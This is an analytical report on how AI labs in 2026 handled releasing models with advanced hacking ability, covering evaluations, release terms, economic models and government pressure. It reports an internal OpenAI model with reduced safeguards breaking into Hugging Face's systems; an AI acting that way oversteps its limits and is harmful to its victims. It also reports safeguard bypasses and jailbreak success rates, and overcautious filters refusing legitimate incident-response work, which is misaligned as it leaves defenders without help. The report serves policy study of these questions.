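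Some observers saw OpenAI as the more cautious company. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that its approach resembled that of forensic toolmakers, who sell only to validated professionals. The comparison fit GPT-5.4-Cyber, but within a week OpenAI had put a stronger model on general sale.

### The case against broad release

The simplest objection is that more users mean more chances of misuse. Williams quotes Jonny Scott of the British company Phoenix Software, who worried that GPT-5.4-Cyber would reach a much broader and more varied group than Mythos. Identity checks only partly reduce this risk, because an attacker can steal a verified user's account. Project Glasswing had the same weakness. Thousands of employees probably had access to Mythos, so the two restricted programmes may have been closer in size than they appear in the table.

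Others doubted how much wider access would help defenders. Patching was already the bottleneck in Anthropic's programme, and Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal, a security company, told SecureWorld that it is also the main constraint for most organisations. If so, giving thousands more people a tool for finding flaws could just add to the backlog of unpatched ones. OpenAI could point to Codex Security, its tool for scanning a customer's code and proposing fixes, which it said had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws. That number comes from OpenAI alone, but it makes sense that people scanning their own code can fix it faster than volunteers who receive reports from a stranger.

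The sharpest criticism was of the public model's safeguards. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had since made several changes, and that its final version blocked every serious bypass confirmed in separate tests by outside experts. But the version it had given the institute was misconfigured, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without that confirmation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *GPT 5.5* that bypassing the safeguards was not trivial, but that people who cared enough would succeed.

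OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for organisations, that its identity and use checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but argues that they reduce the risk enough to let more defenders use powerful tools. It also introduced stricter filters for GPT-5.5, warned that some users might find them annoying at first, and planned to adjust them over time. OpenAI expected strong hacking abilities to become widespread whatever it did, and thought it best to use them for defence first. That argument is strongest if rivals are close behind, because a lab that releases early when rivals are many months away gives attackers an opportunity they would not otherwise have had.

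## How soon did others catch up, and on what terms did they release?

Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, a roughly equal model. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73% in its first report, so that model's score changed by 4.4 points between reports, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

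Catch-up time is the time between one lab's first demonstration of a capability and a rival's model matching it. Nobody trains a frontier model in two weeks, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished when Anthropic made its announcement. The two labs were already close together, and the sixteen-day catch-up time doesn't measure how fast a lab could follow if it started only after hearing the news.

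By the time OpenAI matched Anthropic's April version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic already had a better one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version took over the simulated company network "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the original Mythos Preview. In June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

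### How fast the whole field was moving

AISI also estimates how quickly hacking ability is growing across the leading models. It estimates how long each of a set of self-contained tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin.

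On the February trend, a lab five months behind can manage tasks about half as long as the leader's. But task length is a poor measure of a lead for the models that matter most here, because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit, so the test can't show which model is better or how far either could go on longer tasks.

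The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task is low compared with the up to 100 million that AISI allows in its network simulations. AISI keeps the lower limit because without it the models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The human times are also uncertain, because experts attempted just over a third of the tasks and the times for the rest are only estimates.

The trend up to February still looks fairly solid. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results for software tasks from the research non-profit METR imply 4.2 months. AISI did not know whether the two April models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also warned that none of this shows how the models would perform against a real network with people defending it.

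### Google, Meta and xAI

Google already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but it was also developing a competing tool. This was CodeMender, an agent that finds software flaws and writes fixes for them. Google opened it to selected testers in May and announced a model for it, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on 21 July. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) said the model would at first be available only to governments and trusted partners. It gave much the same reasons as Anthropic had in April, that defenders should have a head start and that wide access would invite misuse. Ordinary customers could use CodeMender's basic functions with Google's general models.

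Unlike Mythos, Google's model was small and cheap. Google trained it further on security work and let CodeMender call it up to five times for each report. Google's reasoning was that searching a large program means trying many paths through the code, which is expensive with a large model. Over a fixed number of runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the security-trained model found 55 distinct confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for the ordinary Flash model and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's own security staff also used it to write an exploit that worked every time against a sensitive internal service, which makes the restriction easier to understand.

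It is harder to tell whether Google had caught up, and its comparisons don't give a date on which one of its models matched Mythos Preview. Google left rivals newer than Opus 4.6, which dates from February, out of one comparison because their safeguards made them refuse the tasks. For CyberGym, a benchmark that tests models on hundreds of known flaws in real software, Google relied on scores that competitors had reported themselves.

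Meta and xAI have no documented response to Mythos, whether a restricted security model, a programme for vetted defenders or a published explanation of why they had neither. xAI's chief had been on the government call before the launch, so the company knew about the model. It may have stayed silent out of caution or indifference, or because it had no comparable model to restrict.

By late July the April result was no longer unusual. UK AISI and CAISI noted that four closed models already released to the public had completed "The Last Ones", the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

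### When could anyone download one?

The developer of a closed model with similar abilities can still filter requests and ban users. The more serious deadline for defenders was the arrival of an open-weight model at the April level, and forecasts of when that would happen varied. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quoted Andrew Strait of AISI as saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Three weeks later, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was no longer possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users.

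Uren was a little early. The best open model at that point was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI both found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Mythos had clearly outclassed at writing exploits. The table shows how the gap then closed.

| Model | Weights available | Closest closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June | Opus 4.6 on single tasks; the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
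| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July | Better than GLM-5.2, well short of the leaders | No estimate |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | About the end of August | Mythos Preview, at building exploits | Just under 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November | Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

How close Kimi K3 came to the leading models depends on the measure. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before April. But on average it reached step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models. The joint assessment also gave models 41 known flaws in V8 and asked for exploits. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

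Z.ai came much closer with GLM-5.3. On 14 August, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. An unnamed researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

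Z.ai's delay was fixed at two weeks. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's policy. Baptista and Chen report its argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a limited number of companies controlling them.

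Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on security exercises, whereas Anthropic said that Mythos's hacking ability came from general improvements. This difference affects how to interpret GLM-5.3's scores. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of newer American models, but did less well on other security and coding tests. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's count of 2,436 flaws found in 269 projects. Z.ai rated fewer than half of those flaws as medium or high in severity.

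The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which even small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had showcased. By that measure, others caught up with Mythos almost immediately, but Anthropic had restricted it mainly for its skill at writing exploits.

Some of the evidence on exploits comes from Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on 29 September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how close that competitor came to its own model. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable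 open-weight model for hacking.

The two labs disagreed far more about safeguards. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. The first two safeguards depend on the model running on Z.ai's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against the protected Claude models.

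Competitors took longer to catch up on long attacks. In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

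Moonshot went further the same month, saying it had reduced the offensive abilities of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). But it did not restrict access to the model. It offered the model to customers at once and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Even after the reported reduction, the model was the first open-weight one to reach Claude Mythos 5's level on simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December. AISI used three new networks with stronger defences than the old ones.

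An open model therefore reached the April level at writing exploits in just under five months, and at long attacks in at most seven months. Logan Graham of Anthropic had predicted that other developers in general would take six to 18 months. However, people who can download a model may not be able to run it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, so many more people can run it.

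Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford many attempts may not need the best model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker model. At those prices, one attempt with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about seventy with V4-Pro.

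### How Anthropic's terms widened

Anthropic loosened its terms while others caught up. In early June it admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public. It passed some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Existing users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which remained restricted. OpenAI had taken a similar approach since April, offering a strong model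 to everyone and fewer refusals to vetted users.

The last step came on 6 October, when Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Security teams could apply for the tier that suited their work. Every tier included the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and relaxed the filters that block security requests. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the Specialized Access tier. By then, GLM-5.3 had been free to download for over a month, so turning away a security team protected much less than it would have in April.

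### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Commey builds a mathematical model on that observation. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program usually can't do any of this, so a restriction meant to protect such people may delay them longer than it delays the agency.

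Commey divides users into sophisticated attackers, scattered defenders, and opportunistic attackers who become active mainly when access is easy. Under restriction, the first two groups each find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ per year and an average wait of 1/λ years. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

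Having a capability early counts for more than having it late, so the model discounts the future at a rate ρ. A group's expected discounted time with the capability is then

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With ρ at 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for the sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for the defenders. The expression always rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster.

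By time t, a group has already found a substitute for the weights with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so publishing them then would add, on average, only e^(−λt) of the full capability. After one year, that fraction is 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders, assuming both groups find the capability equally useful. Opportunistic attackers, the amateurs and petty criminals, would gain almost all of it because they would otherwise have had next to nothing. Withholding the weights therefore does most to stop them and least to stop a well-funded state.

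Sophisticated attackers can gain more from publication than defenders do. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, attackers gain 0.82 from publication and defenders gain 0.22. Attackers who can do five times as much with the model as defenders may also gain more, even if they find a substitute sooner.

Whether publishing is better than withholding can depend on how quickly attackers would find a substitute. Suppose withholding would be better if they could never find one. Its advantage shrinks as attackers get faster, but only up to a limit. Let θ be the advantage when attackers can never find a substitute, divided by the most it can shrink. If θ is between 0 and 1, publishing is better once the attackers' rate exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.75, for example, the threshold is 1.05 per year, or an average wait of about eleven months. If opportunistic misuse or the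 inability to recall the weights would do enough harm, θ exceeds 1 and withholding is better however fast the sophisticated attackers are.

Commey also compared four policies numerically: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. At the illustrative values, early access scored slightly better than publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Commey allowed, and no data yet establish what the values should be. Changing that range moved permanent control's share from as low as 7.7% to as high as 32.3%. The model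 also assumes that selected users never leak access, an assumption that failed on the first day with Mythos.

In one real case, filters on public AI products slowed the defenders but not the attacker. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that had copied OpenAI's staged release in 2019. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI's own investigation found that the intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards. Nobody knows how often filters hinder defenders in this way, but a provider could fix much of the problem by exempting known incident response teams.

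### What defenders did with the time

A head start is useful only if defenders install protection before attackers get an equivalent model. Commey's formula for the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate and τ is the length of the period in years. Take τ as the 4.7 months or so between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and keep the illustrative rate for attackers. If defenders need just under five months on average, as Commey assumes, the chance is about 54%. If they need a year, it falls to 27%.

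The published counts suggest that open-source software took longer still to patch. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and by 2 November they had patched 12%. That left about 4,450 reported flaws unpatched two months after anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting them. The two counts may not cover quite the same flaws, but they imply roughly a hundred patches a month. At that pace, patching the rest would take nearly four years.

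The companies inside Project Glasswing did better. By May, Mozilla's repairs to Firefox alone outnumbered all the patches in Anthropic's public count, so that count must leave out much of what participants fixed in their own products. There is no total for those repairs. Firefox has paid engineers and installs updates automatically, so its users probably gained protection from the months when few others had the capability. Many volunteer projects mainly got a long list of serious flaws that they had not yet had time to fix. A few more months would have helped them little without more people to write and check the patches.

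The danger may also have been smaller than Anthropic feared. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is some evidence that amateurs weren't using the model for a wave of attacks, which would have been hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about skilled intruders, who may stay hidden for months and whose victims rarely learn which model they used.

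## Why did the labs choose different degrees of openness?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and anyone could pay to use it. For the next 47 days, Anthropic kept a model of about the same hacking ability from the public. That difference ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The labs, their critics and American officials have offered explanations ranging from fear of misuse to a shortage of chips. Most have some evidence behind them, but they predict different things, and some do not fit part of the period.

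### Ability and safeguards

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for not releasing it generally. But capability explains the difference between the labs' terms only until 23 April, because OpenAI had nothing as strong as Mythos on sale before then. Afterwards, the labs offered different terms for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, although the UK's AI Security Institute could barely tell the two models apart. Capability doesn't explain the choices made in June either, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

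Anthropic's explanation is that its safeguards had changed by June. In April it said it needed better ways to block dangerous outputs before it could sell such models widely. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

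The dates complicate this account. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general access. Seven days later it announced that its own were ready. Anthropic can hardly have solved the problem in a week, and it had doubled the number of people working on it in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

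More likely, Anthropic had become willing to block more harmless requests. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise, sending most questions about biology and chemistry, and many harmless ones about security, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

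Outside testing gives some support to the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were strong. Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a technique that removes a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and nobody did in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 on weaker evidence, after the same institute had found a serious flaw and before it could confirm the fix. But OpenAI had been diverting suspicious security requests since February, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when it announced Mythos, had no safeguards that blocked them.

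Different confidence in safeguards therefore fits the facts better than different ability. But a lab's confidence depends on how often it expects a safeguard to fail and how much harm it will accept when that happens. Published tests help indicate the expected failure rate, but neither lab said in its launch announcement how much harm it would accept. Outsiders therefore might not be able to tell a cautious lab with good filters from a bold lab with poor ones.

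### Building it first and selling it first

The second lab to reach a dangerous capability adds less to the danger than the first did, so it has less reason to hold back. Anthropic could not have made this argument in early April, when it alone had the capability, but it relied on it once other labs had the capability too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on sale across the industry, and it named GPT-5.5 as one that could do what critics had found Fable doing.

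The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which was the second lab to build such a model but the first to sell one. On 23 April, an attacker could not legally buy help of that quality anywhere else. OpenAI did benefit from the sixteen days that large software companies had spent searching their own code with Mythos, but that is very little time to fix what they found.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed when OpenAI started selling GPT-5.5. OpenAI's programme for verified users began in February, so at least its general approach was not a response to Mythos.

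### Who should hold the tools?

OpenAI objected in principle to any central decision about who may defend themselves. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an April memo to staff of exploiting fear and wanting "a small group of elites" to control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that this was wrong and that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic when the labs urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

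The difference in openness between Anthropic and OpenAI shrank within months, which suggests that the labs were not acting mainly on principle. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, and by October any security team could apply for them. OpenAI, meanwhile, made its top tier harder to enter. As early as June, Axios described the two labs as converging on selective access.

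Beliefs may still have influenced where each lab started, but each lab's stated belief also suited its circumstances. OpenAI already had a system for checking thousands of applicants, so it could reject hand-picked access. Anthropic lacked safeguards it trusted for its new model, and hand-picking users was the quickest way to get the model to anyone.

### Chips and running costs

OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it lacked computing power, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. Dresser's memo also accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep" in not acquiring enough. Some American officials, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*,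 which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

When an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), they were talking about admitting more partners, which takes far less capacity than selling to everyone. At list prices, the $100 million in credits that Anthropic had promised would buy at most 800 billion output tokens. That is generous for a few dozen organisations, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic could have served all its customers.

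Prices fit the theory fairly well. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. A cut that large at general release suggests that the newer model was cheaper to run, although Anthropic could have lowered the price without a matching fall in costs. Even then, Anthropic expected very high demand and brought Fable to subscribers in stages.

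However, a shortage of chips cannot explain whom Anthropic chose. A company short of capacity can raise its price or make customers wait, without selecting them by how many people depend on their software. And in June Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public while restricting Mythos 5, the same model at the same price with fewer safeguards. A shortage may have delayed a general release in April and May, but it was not why Anthropic kept choosing its users after that.

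### "Fear-based marketing"

Ding reports that Sam Altman, in an interview with Core Memory, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Liv McMahon and Joe Tidy of the BBC had a similar suspicion about the whole industry. The Week's *AI arms race* quotes them as writing that exploiting a mix of fear and excitement had become a hallmark of AI companies' marketing.

The best evidence for the charge is that the ban was so short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after saying no existing safeguards were sufficient. The technology newsletter Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathised with the cynics for much the same reason, though it found Fable itself very impressive. Both labs were considering selling shares to the public, and Axios noted that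 selective access let them limit the risk and still earn money.

The warning was probably not mostly advertising, though, because the British government's tests found a real advance over earlier models, and Anthropic itself reported the Linux attacks that had failed. The restriction also cost Anthropic sales. For nearly seven weeks OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, could offer its best model to every business customer, and the two companies were close in revenue (Platformer put their latest reported annual rates at $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI).

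Anthropic's case for publicity is that defenders needed to hear the warning. On 2 June it wrote that many other companies would probably have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse, so defenders had to adapt now. A private briefing would have reached governments and a few large vendors, but not the thousands of organisations that needed to patch faster.

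OpenAI was also an odd source for the complaint. Critics had called its decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and according to Platformer, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. None of this shows that he was wrong about Anthropic. A true warning can also be good advertising, and a company may value it as both. Tests of the model can refute the claim that Anthropic made the danger up, but they can't show how much the prospect of publicity influenced what it announced.

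### When a supplier competes with its customers

Economists have an older reason to be suspicious when a company withholds its best product. A lab that sells access to its models often sells finished products too, and those compete with its customers' products. Anthropic, for instance, supplies models to makers of programming tools and sells a tool of its own, Claude Code. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models one such supplier and a number of rival developers who depend on it. The quality of each application is

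Q = αq + (1 − α)e,

where q is the quality of the model access that the developer gets, e is the developer's own effort, and α is the share of the application's quality that comes from the model. The supplier can give rivals slower or more limited access than it gives itself. Some of their customers will then switch to the supplier's application. But some rivals will also leave the market or find another supplier, and stop paying for access. Besanson finds that the best gap for the supplier, between its own access and what it sells, is

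(1/γ) × { α m S [(1 − S) + s] − pρη/q }.

The first part inside the braces is the profit from customers who switch. It depends on the supplier's profit margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (S), and the share of each rival (s). The second part is the lost revenue from selling access, which depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival enters the market (ρ), and how strongly entry responds to quality (η). The access that rivals receive is q, and γ reflects the cost of providing good access. When the expression in braces is positive, the supplier gains by treating its rivals worse.

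A company that earns most of its revenue from its own applications therefore has more to gain from restricting access than one that mainly sells access. Besanson estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales to businesses and developers, while only about a third of OpenAI's comes from developer access. If only this part of the model mattered, OpenAI should have been more restrictive than Anthropic.

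Besanson adds two quantities for the case where a lab withholds an entire model. The tier gap τ is the difference in ability between the withheld model and the best public one, divided by the ability of the withheld model. The exclusivity κ is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the withheld model. The supplier's gain rises with τ as long as some customers are excluded, and with κ as long as the withheld model is better. A lab that leads the field therefore has a commercial reason to keep its best model for a few partners, whatever it thinks about safety.

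For Mythos in April 2026, Besanson sets τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95. Their product is between 0.24 and 0.38, above the 0.2 threshold at which the paper suggests regulators might start asking questions. Besanson stresses that such figures are illustrative and that many inputs are matters of judgement. That caution is warranted, since about 50 organisations out of more than 300,000 business customers would put κ above 0.999 rather than at 0.95. The paper also reports an access gap of 0.27 for Google, but with the values it lists, the formula gives Google at most about 0.05, because S(1 − S) is never more than a quarter.

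Besanson's reasoning is more useful than the numbers, and three facts from 2026 bear on it. Anthropic gave Mythos to Google and Microsoft, its direct competitors, and to the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It built its own security product, Claude Security, on public models such as Opus 4.8, though a company trying to shut out competitors would have used its best model. OpenAI began selling a model comparable to Mythos after sixteen days, but Besanson's conclusion that the gains last as long as the supplier withholds the model assumes a single supplier. The paper leaves competition among several suppliers to future work.

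A commercial incentive doesn't make a restriction harmful. Besanson adds that limiting a model to a few partners can benefit society if it prevents enough damage, and proposes three conditions for presuming that a restriction is really about safety: the company should publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and say what would lead to wider release. Besanson judged that Anthropic met all three in April. It is doubtful that Anthropic met the second, since many suppliers to hospitals, water companies and power grids had to wait until June.

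### Pressure from Washington

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, before the company announced Mythos, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Just Security. Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that agencies were trying to get the model anyway. By the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios.

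No account of the launch reports that the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos, but officials did help to keep the programme small. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the White House had objected to a plan that would have brought the total to about 120 organisations. So for part of the spring, Anthropic wanted to be more open than it was. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations, after what it said were several weeks of working closely with the government.

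On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government intervened much more forcefully by imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the restricted model.

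Anthropic disagreed. It said that the technique had led Fable to identify several flaws and write code exploiting one of them, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

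Anthropic's feud with the administration is a poor explanation for the difference between the labs, because the administration later pressured OpenAI too. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Government pressure explains several delays and one sudden withdrawal, but not why Anthropic decided in April to keep Mythos from the public.

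That first decision is hard to explain from public evidence, because fear of misuse, a shortage of chips and a wish for attention would each have led Anthropic to give an expensive model to a few famous companies. OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-5.5 is just as hard to explain, because trust in its filters, a belief in wide access and the hope of winning customers would each have favoured it. To tell these motives apart, outsiders would need to know how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April and what launch date OpenAI had planned before it heard of Mythos. The same companies handled an earlier danger differently, and that case may help explain their choices.

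### Biological weapons in 2025

Between May and August 2025, four labs released models with extensive knowledge of biology. Three said at launch that their model might have reached, or be approaching, the point where it could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Model | Released in 2025 | What the lab concluded | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May | It could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections | Paying customers and developers |
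| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | It published no safety report at launch; a model card in August described filters for biological and chemical weapons | Subscribers and developers |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July | It treated the model as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence | Paying subscribers |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 1 August | The model had reached an early-warning level | Subscribers to its most expensive plan |

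For Opus 4, Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model's weights and used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The classifiers covered a narrow set of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI likewise monitored ChatGPT agent's conversations for dangerous requests, and it trained the agent to refuse them.

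These releases are evidence against some of the explanations for the labs' choices in 2026. Anthropic drew public attention to the danger of Opus 4 while selling it, so it did not need a restricted launch to get a warning into the news. It also had no fixed preference for limiting risky models to a small group of chosen users. The size of the possible harm can't have been decisive either, because an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than almost any cyberattack.

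One important difference is that a head start helps defenders more against hacking than against pathogens. A software company that gets Mythos early can find a flaw, fix it and send the repair to millions of machines. Vaccines and treatments for an unknown pathogen take much longer to develop, and each protects against only some threats. Just Security makes the general point that programmes like Project Glasswing are especially suited to hacking, because attackers and the people who can repair a flaw use the same skill to find it. It adds that other dangers may need a different response.

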